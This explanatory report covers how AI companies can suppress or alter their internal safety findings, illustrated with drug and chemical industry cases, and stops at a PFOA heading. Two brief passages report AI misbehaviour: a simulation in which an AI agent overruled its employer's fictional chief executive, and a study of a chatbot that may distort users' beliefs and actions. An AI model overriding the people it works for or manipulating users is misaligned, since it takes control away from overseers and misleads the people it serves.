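# Protecting the independence of internal safety research inside AI companies

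## What internal safety research is and how a finding can be lost

In internal safety research, a company's staff or paid contractors study the harm that its products or systems could do. At developers of artificial intelligence (AI) such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, this includes testing models before release, searching records of real conversations for signs of harm, and setting up artificial situations to see how a model behaves. The companies use the results when deciding whether to release or change a model, and some results are published as papers or blog posts.

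The employer largely decides what happens to the rest. Suppression means keeping a finding from people who need it by blocking, delaying, abandoning or never starting the work. Alteration means changing a study's outcomes, analysis or wording to make the result look better than it was. Both also happen outside AI. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 publications and found that companies in eight sectors, including drug and chemical makers, used the same five broad strategies to influence science. Because the review drew on literature about corporate influence, it can show which methods companies use but not how often they use them.

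### Four meanings of independence

When a company calls its safety researchers independent, it may mean that they have any of four freedoms. The first is the freedom to choose the question, even one that threatens a profitable product. The second is to run the study, which includes picking the method, getting the data and finishing the analysis, without interference from anyone with a stake in the result. The third is to tell decision-makers, so that a warning reaches the people who can delay a release. The fourth is to tell outsiders, such as regulators, other scientists and the public.

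A team can have some of these freedoms without the others. Researchers who choose their own topics and have full access to data may still need permission to publish. A visiting academic may see only the data that the company selects, even with a firm right to publish. Good methods do not make up for a missing freedom. According to *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, industry funding biases studies of human health in favour of the sponsor's product even when the methods meet high standards, because the sponsor can still influence how researchers frame the question, conduct the study and how completely they report it.

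### The incentive

The company holds the data, pays the researcher and is harmed by unfavorable findings. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only the developers have: logs of how users interact with a model, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust the model, and internal test scores. Outsiders without special access cannot test an unreleased model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a concern that the public had no way to check.

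Bad news can bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. It can also concern something that customers like. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user feedback, people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion. Fixing this kind of problem may therefore make a product less popular. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic and the finding was still published, so this incentive does not always keep a finding from coming out.

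Its effect on the choice of topics is harder to measure. Strauss and colleagues sorted 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability and found that only 4% of the corporate ones dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. The figure for universities was only 6%, even though they don't sell chatbots, and a lack of data may be holding academics back. A count of published papers also can't show whether a company never studied a topic or studied it and didn't publish the results.

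Moving safety research out of AI companies would be a poor way to protect its independence. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, but the study also stresses the value of industry's data and talent.

### One finding, eight stages

Take an invented case. A company's chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 2,000 answers to questions about prescription medicines: it tells people to stop at once a drug that they should come off slowly. If users ask ten million such questions a week, 5,000 of the answers are dangerous. Rates this low are realistic for in-house research. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs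 of suicidal planning or intent. (Those figures count users in distress, not bad answers.)

The finding begins as a question about whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines. A manager can stop the research at this stage by assigning the researcher to something else. The company can also fund research on a more comfortable question, such as whether the chatbot helps people remember their pills. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* cites internal documents from 1959 to 1971 showing that the sugar industry did much the same. It funded research into a vaccine against tooth decay, which drew attention away from eating less sugar.

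A finding can be lost at the design stage if the test is too small. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. If a model answers one in 2,000 queries dangerously, the chance that 1,000 test questions produce no dangerous answer is 0.9995 to the power of 1,000, or about 61%. With 10,000 questions, it is below 1%. A company that chooses the smaller test will probably see a clean result without anyone having cheated. One better design, used by Jones and colleagues, is to sample many answers to each question, estimate how likely each question is to produce a bad one, and extrapolate from the riskiest questions. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

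Next the researcher needs data. The company can refuse access to the logs, delete them on a short schedule or supply a sample that leaves out the harmful conversations. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing users, covered people who used the company's app but not business customers who reached the model through its programming interface. If the dangerous advice mostly appeared in a pharmacy's own app, such a study would miss most of it.

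Analysis leaves even more room for discretion. Suppose that an automated classifier reads a million answers, of which 500 are dangerous. On a lenient setting it catches 450 of them, along with 5,000 false alarms that people must weed out by hand. On a strict setting it catches 200 and raises few false alarms. A researcher who counts only what the strict setting catches will report one dangerous answer in 5,000, when the true rate is one in 2,000. Both settings are defensible, and OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measuring such rare events can significantly change the numbers it reports. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant first number on a later estimate. She ran 2,430 versions of one experiment, varying such things as the model, the prompt and the handling of outliers.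 The results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Each extra run takes seconds and costs pennies, and researchers can publish a paper without mentioning the runs they discarded.

In the write-up, "told users to stop their medication" can become "gave incomplete guidance", and the rate can move to an appendix. Omissions can also be slight. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a simulation in which Anthropic tested how an AI agent would act if it believed its employer was concealing a serious safety risk. The company's 14,000-word post did not mention that the person the agent overruled was a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose name appeared only in the transcripts. The omission did not change the result, but people who read only the post missed a detail that many would have found interesting.

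An internal warning has to get from the researcher to someone who can act on it. Each manager along the way may shorten it, soften it or ask for more evidence until the launch has passed. Lawyers may tell staff to put nothing in writing, or to send everything through them in the hope of gaining legal privilege, which lets a client keep confidential legal advice out of court and away from regulators. Legg and colleagues list following legal advice to limit internal communication among the ways companies have masked their knowledge of harm. If executives receive the warning and ignore it, they have made a bad decision with the facts in hand, which is a different failure from suppression. Only a record of what they received can show which of the two happened.

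Whether a finding is reported to the authorities depends first on whether any law requires it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a California Legislature bill analysis (2025). The act also protects whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger from inside an organisation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the protection covers reports of violations of the law and of dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Bad advice about medicines, spread thinly across thousands of strangers, may well fall outside both the reporting rule and the whistleblower protection. The company could then lawfully stay silent, and a researcher who went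 to the state might have no protection under this act.

Publication is the last stage at which a finding can be lost. A company with a veto can block a paper, and one with no deadline for approval can delay it until a newer model has replaced the one it describes. By this stage a draft exists, and colleagues have probably read it. When researchers are not allowed to study a question at all, there is almost no record, so the documented cases of suppression probably over-represent the late stages.

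### Shaping the evidence within the law

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies shape what the world knows about their products. Four of the mechanisms it describes matter most here.

The simplest way to lose a finding is to bury it: the company finds a harm and does not disclose it. Scientists in the industry generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, which makes this easy. The article's examples include asbestos makers, Exxon's early climate research, and allegations by Meta employees that the company hid research on risks to children.

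Selective publishing means releasing only favorable findings. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed or backfired, and they think it unlikely that the bans were the first measure the company tried. Their inference is reasonable, but outsiders cannot test it.

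Design bias comes from choices that each look normal. In one study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value (the chance of a result at least this large if there were no real effect) below 0.1, a lenient standard. Later collaborations on possible harms in the 2020 US election corrected strictly for the number of tests. One of them found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After correction the p-value was 0.076, and the researchers called the result not significant, although it would have met the 0.1 threshold used in the study of benefits.

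With selective access, the company chooses which outsiders may study it and on what terms. Meta had to approve every experimental design in the election project, and the project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". The researchers had registered their plans in advance, but it emerged only later that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, which reduced how much of it users saw.

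Bak-Coleman and colleagues stress that these mechanisms do not typically involve fraud or other lawbreaking, so an investigator who looks only for forged data or broken rules will miss most of the problem. Their evidence comes largely from social media companies, Meta far more than any other, and from leaks, which are not a random sample. They extend the argument to AI companies because these have similar incentives and similar control over data.

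Academic researchers can have ties to the industry too. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in leading journals. It found that 49% had recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20% of the 295 revealed such ties to readers.

### Good reasons for keeping a finding private

Some secrecy is justified. A finding may be an information hazard, a true result that could help someone do harm if published, such as a working method for getting around a model's safeguards. Conversation logs contain details of illnesses, quarrels and confessions that users never agreed to publish. A detailed paper may reveal trade secrets about how a company trains its models. Early results may be wrong, and a false alarm makes the next warning easier to dismiss. Writing a paper also takes weeks that a small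 team could spend fixing the problem.

*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, covers most of these reasons and concludes that the ordinary ones, such as lack of time and results too minor for a paper, likely explain most unpublished safety work. The essay also lists commercial motives. A company may want to be known as the only safe developer, may not want to advertise a problem it has not solved, or may have found a remedy it considers too expensive to use. The author admits to speculating in places, and outsiders cannot tell whether a finding went unpublished for ordinary or commercial reasons.

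One can check how much secrecy a given reason justifies. An information hazard justifies cutting the dangerous details, which requires a redaction right (the power to remove specified information from a text that will otherwise appear) but seldom a veto. Privacy rules out publishing people's conversations, but Sharma and colleagues published rates and summaries without showing any raw user data. Unfinished work justifies a delay with an end date. In the invented case, the company could publish the rate of dangerous answers and the drugs involved without harming anyone. None of these reasons justifies keeping the result from the company's own decision-makers.

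### The safeguards in brief

A structural safeguard is a rule, contract, office or law that protects a finding whoever is in charge. Safety researchers can report to someone who is not responsible for the product's sales, so that a product manager cannot quietly end a study or withhold a warning. A publication right lets a researcher publish without the company's consent, usually after a fixed review period in which the company may comment or ask for cuts. Registration records a study and its planned outcomes in a dated list before anyone knows the results. This exposes abandoned studies and switched outcomes, but a company that has already looked at the data can still register only what suits it.

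Data retention means keeping raw data, logs and drafts for a set time so that others can reconstruct a finding. Whistleblower channels let staff report a warning that has been blocked. They need rules against retaliation, which means dismissing, demoting, suing or cutting the pay of someone because they raised a concern. Outside audit access lets people whom the company does not employ examine internal findings. Some of them are embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its staff and systems. Incentives to look for harm, such as legal protection for companies that search for it and disclose what they find, are meant to keep companies from suppressing findings in the easiest way, by never doing the research.

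## How drug companies blocked or changed their own findings

Each of these safeguards addresses a way that companies have already lost or changed a finding. The drug industry's methods are well documented because lawsuits, regulators and medical journals have opened some companies' files far enough for outsiders to trace a single result from the researchers to the public. In each of the four cases below, a company paid for a study, the study produced a result that threatened a profitable drug, and the company then blocked or changed that result.

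### Synthroid

Levothyroxine replaces thyroid hormone in people whose thyroid gland makes too little of it. One brand, Synthroid, dominated a US market worth $600 million a year. Its maker, Flint Laboratories, claimed that rival versions were not bioequivalent, meaning that they did not deliver the same amount of the drug into the blood at the same speed, but nobody had run a good enough trial to settle the question. In 1987 Flint asked Betty Dong, a pharmacy researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to run one. Dong had published a letter favouring Synthroid the year before, and both she and Flint expected the trial to favour it too.

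The fullest account is *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA. Rennie was a deputy editor at JAMA, which had a stake in the dispute, but the editorial draws on letters and memos from the university, the company and the regulator.

Dong's team gave patients four preparations in random order, two brands and two generics, for at least six weeks each. The researchers did not know which was which. By the end of 1990 they had found that all four were bioequivalent by the general criteria of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This finding had more to do with money than with harm, but the company's response would have worked just as well against a safety finding.

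Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent four years attacking the study. It listed scores of supposed flaws, including failures to follow procedures that the protocol (the written study plan) had never required, and complained to the university's chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor problems. Boots had sent its own people to check on the work about three times a year during the study, and they had raised nothing serious.

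JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994 and scheduled it for January 25, 1995, but Dong withdrew it twelve days before that date. In 1988 she had signed a contract under which the data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company. The university forbade such vetoes but did not yet review all contracts centrally, and Dong had thought the clause was routine. A university lawyer had at first told her it was unlikely to cause a problem. A new lawyer, knowing that Boots was up for sale and might claim large damages, told her the university would not defend the researchers if the company sued. Dong's senior co-author said the company had twice threatened to sue if sales suffered, which the company denied.

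The chemical company BASF bought Boots's drug business for $1.4 billion in March 1995 and made it part of its subsidiary Knoll. Company employees then published Dong's data. Their 16-page article corrected for patients' starting hormone levels and reached the opposite conclusion. Dong's team had rejected that correction, partly because it produced negative values. The article did not acknowledge the people who had done the study, and its lead author was an associate editor of the journal that printed it. Dong's own paper was blocked, so readers had only the altered version.

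The company also kept the result from the FDA. The agency had objected to an earlier company article that claimed an advantage for Synthroid based on 48 hours of observing healthy volunteers. In a letter of July 1995, Knoll told the FDA that it knew of no study, published or conducted, that met the stricter requirements for testing bioequivalence in patients. Knoll had had the results of such a study since 1990, and the same letter dismissed that study as worthless. In November 1996 the FDA concluded that Knoll had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid.

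By then the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the story on its front page. Under pressure from the FDA, Knoll agreed that month to stop blocking the paper, and JAMA published it in April 1997, more than six years after the team got its result. Dong and her colleagues estimated that consumers would save $356 million a year if half of all levothyroxine prescriptions were for generics, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). On that assumption, the delay cost consumers over $2 billion.

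Knoll's president, Carter Eckert, had defended the company by calling the study flawed and a risk to millions of patients. Knoll later apologised for blocking the paper but continued to dispute its conclusions. In *Bioequivalence of Levothyroxine Preparations*, Wartofsky (1997) also wrote about the study's shortcomings, and Rennie conceded that some individual patients' hormone levels differed between preparations even though the averages matched. Scientists could debate these weaknesses properly only after the paper was published.

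The contract alone was enough to block the finding at the last stage, publication. Other institutions that might have helped did not. The American Thyroid Association, which got more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, debated writing to ask the company to allow publication, but its members narrowly voted against it.

### Paxil and Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), paid for Study 329 to test whether its antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil in North America and Seroxat in Britain) helped adolescents. Doctors at 12 centres gave 275 patients aged 12 to 18 either paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant), or a placebo for eight weeks. The protocol named two primary outcomes, which would determine whether the trial had succeeded, and six secondary ones.

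Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, found from internal documents that paroxetine did not significantly beat the placebo on any of the eight outcomes. On the main depression scale, patients on paroxetine improved by 10.7 points and those on the placebo by 9.1. That 1.6-point difference was smaller than the 4 points the protocol had set as large enough to matter to patients.

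The company knew this by 1998. That year its medical affairs team wrote a confidential paper on how to handle Study 329 and a second trial, Study 377, in which the placebo had done better than the drug. The Canadian medical journal CMAJ obtained the document and published its main points (CMAJ, 2004). The team advised that stating that the drug had not been shown to work would be "commercially unacceptable" because it would undermine the drug's profile. It recommended publishing the positive data from Study 329. A GSK spokeswoman replied that the memo "draws an inappropriate conclusion and is not consistent with the facts", and said the company had communicated its data to doctors and followed all the rules on submitting safety data to regulators.

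The 2001 article on Study 329, in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*, called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents with major depression. Jureidini and colleagues found that the researchers had tested at least 19 outcomes beyond the eight that failed, then replaced four of the failures with the four new outcomes that were positive. One of the new outcomes does not appear in any document until more than a year after the company learned which patients had taken which drug.

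A useless drug will look effective on some measure if researchers try enough of them. With 27 independent measures and the usual p-value threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is one minus 0.95 to the power of 27, or about 75%. Measures of depression overlap, so the figure for this trial would differ. One of the four positive results, on a single question about depressed mood, had a p-value of 0.001, which would remain significant after a strict correction for 27 tests. But nobody had chosen that question in advance, so the result was at most a reason to run another trial.

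The article also blurred two similar-sounding outcomes. Under the protocol, a patient "responded" if the depression score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. The p-value for that primary outcome was 0.11, but it was 0.02 if only a final score of 8 or below counted. The article gave the second result where readers would expect the first, and its text wrongly stated that paroxetine had beaten the placebo on response. The article's defenders pointed to a table that accurately reported all eight of its outcomes, but few readers of a trial report study the tables that closely.

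The reporting also understated paroxetine's harms. The company's coding system classified suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability". The published article then grouped psychiatric problems under "nervous system" with headaches and dizziness, which are common in people on a placebo. That group had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on the placebo. Without headaches and dizziness, it had 61 and 15.

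James McCafferty, a senior scientist at the company, had tried to disclose more. He wrote a paragraph for a 1999 draft reporting that 11 patients on paroxetine had had serious adverse events, compared with two on the placebo. He listed worsening depression, emotional lability and hostility among the events that might be related to the drug. Later edits removed his mentions of overdose and mania, and in the published version the only event that doctors had linked to paroxetine was one patient's headache.

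According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a medical communications company produced all the drafts of the article with limited input from the named authors, who deny that it was ghostwritten. They say they believed the drug worked and that they had chosen the wrong depression scale. Jureidini and colleagues accept that sincere belief could lead people to hunt for better outcomes, but they do not accept that it explains the confusion of the two definitions or the rewording of the harms. GSK maintained that the article reflected the authors' "honestly-held views". A 2001 memo to its sales representatives praised the drug's "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in adolescents.

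The full correction came in 2015, almost 18 years after the company unblinded the results. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the trial in the medical journal BMJ, following the original protocol. They concluded that paroxetine was neither effective nor safe for these patients. Their efficacy figures matched those in the company's own clinical report of 1998, so the right numbers had been in its files all along. The count of patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour, however, depended on who was counting:

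| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's clinical report, 1998 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| BMJ reanalysis, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The 2015 count can be disputed. It includes events while patients were coming off the drug, and Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that other reasonable decisions about a few patients would change it. They also disclosed that two of the team, David Healy and Jon Jureidini, had worked as experts for people suing GSK. The company gave them access to about 77,000 pages of patient records, but only through a remote desktop so slow that they checked the records of 93 patients. At least 1,000 pages were missing. Still, the company's own count was already seven to one. British regulators, looking at several trials, found suicidal behaviour 1.5 to 3.2 times as often in children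 on paroxetine as in those on a placebo, and in June 2003 they advised doctors not to prescribe paroxetine to anyone under 18.

In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including charges that it unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents and helped prepare and publish a misleading article. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal that published the article attached its first warning, an "expression of concern", only on September 30, 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing. The journal had still not retracted the article and was continuing its review.

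### Vioxx

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in September 2004, after research had linked it to heart attacks and strokes. More than three years earlier, a Merck statistician had found that patients taking it in two trials were dying at about three times the rate of those on a placebo. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) reconstructs what happened next from documents disclosed in lawsuits.

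Merck had hoped that rofecoxib (Vioxx) would prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. One trial, protocol 091, followed 692 people for a year, all of whom probably or possibly had the disease. Another, protocol 078, followed 1,457 people with mild cognitive impairment for up to four years. In an internal memo of April 8, 2001, a company statistician combined the deaths from both trials and found that people on the drug had died at about three times the rate of those on placebo (hazard ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77). The difference was unlikely to be due to chance. In July, Merck sent the FDA a safety report that gave different counts and concluded that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk.

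| Deaths | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 |
| Independent analysis of the complete data | 57 of 1,069 | 29 of 1,074 |

The first two rows differ because Merck changed the rules for counting deaths, which made the drug look safer in both trials. The internal memo used an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every patient in their randomly assigned group even if they stop taking the drug. For protocol 078, the report to the FDA counted only deaths during treatment or within 14 days of its end. That lowered the number of deaths on rofecoxib from 21 to 15 and left the number on placebo at nine. For protocol 091, Merck used a longer window than in the memo, including three months after the trial ended. That raised the number of deaths on rofecoxib from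 13 to 14 and the number on placebo from three to eight.

Counting only deaths during treatment can be legitimate. Psaty and Kronmal acknowledge that if a drug is dangerous only while people take it, adding later deaths can hide the effect. But the plan for these trials called for an intention-to-treat analysis of safety, and the company had already done one.

The FDA noticed a problem even in the figures it received. In December 2001 it asked whether the trial's safety board and ethics boards knew about the extra deaths in protocol 091, and whether they had considered if it was ethical to continue protocol 078. Merck replied that 078 had no safety monitoring board, and that it had not told the ethics boards because it did not believe there was a safety issue. It called the differences small and most consistent with chance. Yet a month earlier, Merck had circulated slides for an internal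 meeting with a combined analysis of these two trials and a third. The risk of death was significantly higher on rofecoxib than on the placebo, at 2.43 times when counting only time on the drug (p = 0.015) and 2.56 times by intention to treat (p = 0.001).

Protocol 078 continued for about two more years, during which another 20 patients on rofecoxib died, compared with 12 on the placebo. The FDA received the intention-to-treat data in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment. Articles on the two trials, published in 2004 and 2005, gave the numbers of deaths but no statistical tests, and both called the drug "generally well tolerated". Merck employed eight of the later article's 11 authors. According to HealthDay's *Vioxx Court Documents Show Minimized Mortality Risk*, a companion study in JAMA found that Merck employees had often written papers on which an academic then appeared as first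 author.

American Medical News (2008) reported that Merck called the charges in the two studies "false, misleading" or lacking context, and said it had provided complete mortality data. Psaty and Kronmal agree that the FDA had the data by 2003. They object that the agency did not see the company's own most worrying analysis in 2001, when it was asking whether the trial should go on. Kronmal had been a paid expert for people suing Merck, which is a reason to check the work, and readers can check it against the underlying documents, which the two put online.

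Unlike the findings of Study 329, this one was not changed during analysis, but it did not reach the regulator or the ethics boards, and it was left out of the journal articles. The public learned the memo's figures from a trial in New Jersey and then from JAMA in April 2008, seven years after the statistician wrote the memo.

### Trasylol

Surgeons used Bayer's drug Trasylol (aprotinin) to reduce bleeding during heart operations. The essay *Dangerous Deception* reports that a January 2006 study linked the drug to a 55% increase in heart attacks or heart failure after uncomplicated coronary surgery and a 181% increase in strokes and other brain damage. The FDA called a meeting of outside advisers for September 21 to review the drug's safety.

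Bayer had paid a research contractor to examine the hospital records of 67,000 patients who had coronary bypass surgery, 30,000 of whom received Trasylol. The preliminary results suggested that the drug raised the risk of death, kidney failure, heart failure and stroke. Harris (2006) reported in *Bayer failed to report risks of drug* that Bayer's scientists attended an FDA advisory committee meeting on Trasylol but did not mention the study. The committee backed the drug's safety and efficacy by 18 votes with one abstention, and Bayer announced the result the same day in *FDA Advisory Committee Strongly Endorses Use of Trasylol® in CABG Surgery Patients* (2006).

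The FDA learned of Bayer's study less than a week after the meeting. According to the journalist Pringle (2010), Alexander Walker, the Harvard professor who had led the study, told the FDA about it after learning that the committee had not heard of it. A news story reposted in CBG Network's *Keycode Bayer 274* also credits a researcher who worked for a contractor with telling the agency. Fierce Biotech's *Bayer kept Trasylol safety study hidden from FDA* reports that the scientist asked Bayer to release the data, and the FDA's public warning of September 29 mentions only that Bayer told the agency about the study on September 27. These accounts are compatible if Walker spoke to both the FDA and Bayer, and Bayer then told the FDA itself.

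Bayer first said that it had "mistakenly" left the study out, and hired an outside lawyer to investigate. In its summary of the lawyer's report, Bayer said that only two employees, in its drug safety office in Germany, knew that the results had arrived. They had doubts about the methods and sent the contractor written questions on September 18. When no answer came before the meeting, they thought it was premature to disclose anything. Bayer called this a serious error of judgment. Managers had separately intended to tell the FDA that the study existed, but nobody passed the information on. Bayer attributed this to human error, not an intent to conceal.

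The two employees' scientific worry was reasonable. Doctors had chosen who got Trasylol rather than assigning it at random, and they may have given it to sicker patients. But the two published studies before the committee had the same weakness, and the advisers' job was to judge how much weight such evidence deserved. A preliminary result with a note about its flaws would have helped them more than no result.

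Even if Bayer's account is entirely right, the finding did not reach the people who needed it at the one meeting called to discuss it. Bayer responded by expanding an internal committee's role to include overseeing studies of this kind. According to Duke Health's *Study Confirms Cardiac Surgery Drug Increases Death Rate*, Bayer suspended US sales in November 2007 after researchers in Canada stopped a trial early, and a larger study then confirmed that the drug raised death rates.

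Dong and Walker worked outside the companies that paid for their research, and both had the results. Walker's warning reached the FDA within days, but Dong's paper took more than six years to be published, largely because of her contract and the university's refusal to defend her. McCafferty and Merck's statistician were employees, and what they wrote and calculated stayed in company files until courts made the companies open them.

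### What lawsuits reveal and what they miss

Much of the evidence on Study 329 and Vioxx comes from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. In the Paxil litigation, every document was confidential at first. The law firm Baum Hedlund hired Jureidini to review about 10,000 pages, then challenged the secrecy of certain documents, arguing that they contained no trade secrets. Some of these became public. For the 2008 article, Jureidini and McHenry had their third author, who had seen none of the confidential documents, check that it relied only on public ones. They also say that nothing still secret contradicts the documents they cite, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

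Documents like these are strong evidence of what a company knew and when, because employees wrote them at the time, mostly for one another. A dated memo that reports a hazard ratio is hard to explain away years later. These documents are much weaker evidence of how often companies suppress findings.

A case usually gets to court only if people can show an injury, connect it to a product and find a lawyer who expects to win more than the case will cost. Deaths among users of a bestselling drug can meet those conditions. A small rise in a common complaint, or bad advice spread as thinly as the invented chatbot's, probably won't. A settlement may also end the case before the documents become public. The plaintiffs' lawyers choose which documents to fight over, and they have little reason to publish the ones that help the company. The resulting record may make the companies in it look worse than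 their full files would, and it omits companies that nobody sued.

Studies that start from a list of trials or researchers avoid this problem. Jureidini and colleagues cite a comparison of 112 trials with their protocols, which found that the primary outcomes in 62% of the trials did not match those in the published article. Le Noury and colleagues cite a review of 142 studies of six psychiatric drugs, in which 94 of the 151 deaths recorded in the trial summaries were missing from the journal articles. Changed outcomes and missing harms are common well beyond the famous cases, although a mismatch does not show whether anyone meant to mislead.

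Deliberate delay is harder to count. Rennie describes a survey of 2,100 life scientists at universities, in which almost 20% had held back results for more than six months. Of those, 28% said that one purpose was to slow the spread of unwelcome results. That is about one in 20 of the scientists surveyed, and the true share may be higher, since few people like to admit to it. The survey did not establish whether the sponsors or the scientists wanted the delay.

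## How chemical companies kept findings from workers and regulators

Lawsuits have opened chemical companies' files too. Makers of vinyl chloride, PFOA and PFOS had evidence that these chemicals could harm people, but for years they kept much of it from officials and from the workers and neighbours exposed to them. Monsanto, by contrast, did not disclose how much it had contributed to a published review that declared its weedkiller safe.

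### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC, the plastic in water pipes, flooring and packaging. Until 1975, American factories could legally expose workers to air containing 500 parts per million (ppm) of it. *Vinyl Chloride* (Sass, Castleman and Wallinga, 2005) traces the industry's private doubts about that limit back to 1959, when repeated exposure to 200 ppm caused microscopic damage in rabbits' livers. A toxicologist at Dow Chemical then wrote to his counterpart at B.F. Goodrich that 500 ppm would cause "rather appreciable injury" to anyone who inhaled it through a normal working week. He asked his counterpart to keep this opinion confidential, but to use it as he saw fit in Goodrich's own plants.

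In late 1972 the manufacturers received a briefing on experiments by the cancer researcher Cesare Maltoni. Animals had developed liver and kidney cancers at exposures as low as 250 ppm, half the legal limit for workers. In the summer of 1973, industry representatives avoided mentioning the results when they met US government officials.

The public learned of the danger in early 1974, when newspapers reported that three workers at a Goodrich plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died. They had angiosarcoma of the liver, the same rare cancer Maltoni had found in his animals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the exposure limit from 500 ppm to 1 ppm, effective April 1975. Industry spokespeople predicted plant closures, but nearly all US plants met the new limit in less than two years, and sales kept growing.

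Another team had already published evidence in 1971 linking vinyl chloride to cancer in animals, according to *Vinyl chloride carcinogenesis* (Duck, 1975), a summary by a BP scientist. But officials lacked evidence of tumours at levels that workers could legally breathe. Cancers like these usually take many years to develop, so disclosure in 1972 would probably not have saved the three workers in Louisville, but it could have spared their colleagues more than a year of heavy exposure.

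Sass worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The article's account of the 1970s relies on the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner. According to *Combining Social Science and Environmental Health Research for Community Engagement*, the two historians obtained their documents while working on litigation and later used them to start a public archive, where others can check them.

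The industry also reportedly pressured a researcher to recant a finding after publication. A 1991 study sponsored by the Chemical Manufacturers Association found 23 deaths from cancers of the brain and central nervous system among vinyl chloride workers, when the researchers had expected about 13. Two years later, two of the four authors wrote that the chemical was probably not the cause. Sass and colleagues quote a *Houston Chronicle* investigation that found that one of the two, Wong, had published the study without the sponsor's permission and that association members had then spent months trying to make him recant. Wong denied that anyone had pressured him. Chemical companies gave copies of the retraction to their lawyers, who used it to defend brain cancer cases.

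Scientists continued to disagree about whether vinyl chloride causes brain cancer. In *Vinyl Chloride and U.S. EPA Research*, Price (2005) objected on behalf of the industry's trade association that Sass and colleagues had ignored seven recent articles with the opposite conclusion. According to Sass and colleagues' summary of the letter, Price objected to their account of a later government risk assessment and did not dispute the industry's silence in 1973.

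### The duty to report substantial risk

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. Section 8(e) requires any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. A company is exempt only if it knows that EPA already has adequate information.

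This threshold is low, because a company must report without waiting for conclusive proof of harm. The duty continues until EPA has the information, and each day of delay can add to the fine. If the law had existed in 1973, it would very likely have covered Maltoni's results. But the law lets the company decide whether a study meets the threshold, and EPA does not see the studies the company decides not to report.

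### PFOA at DuPont

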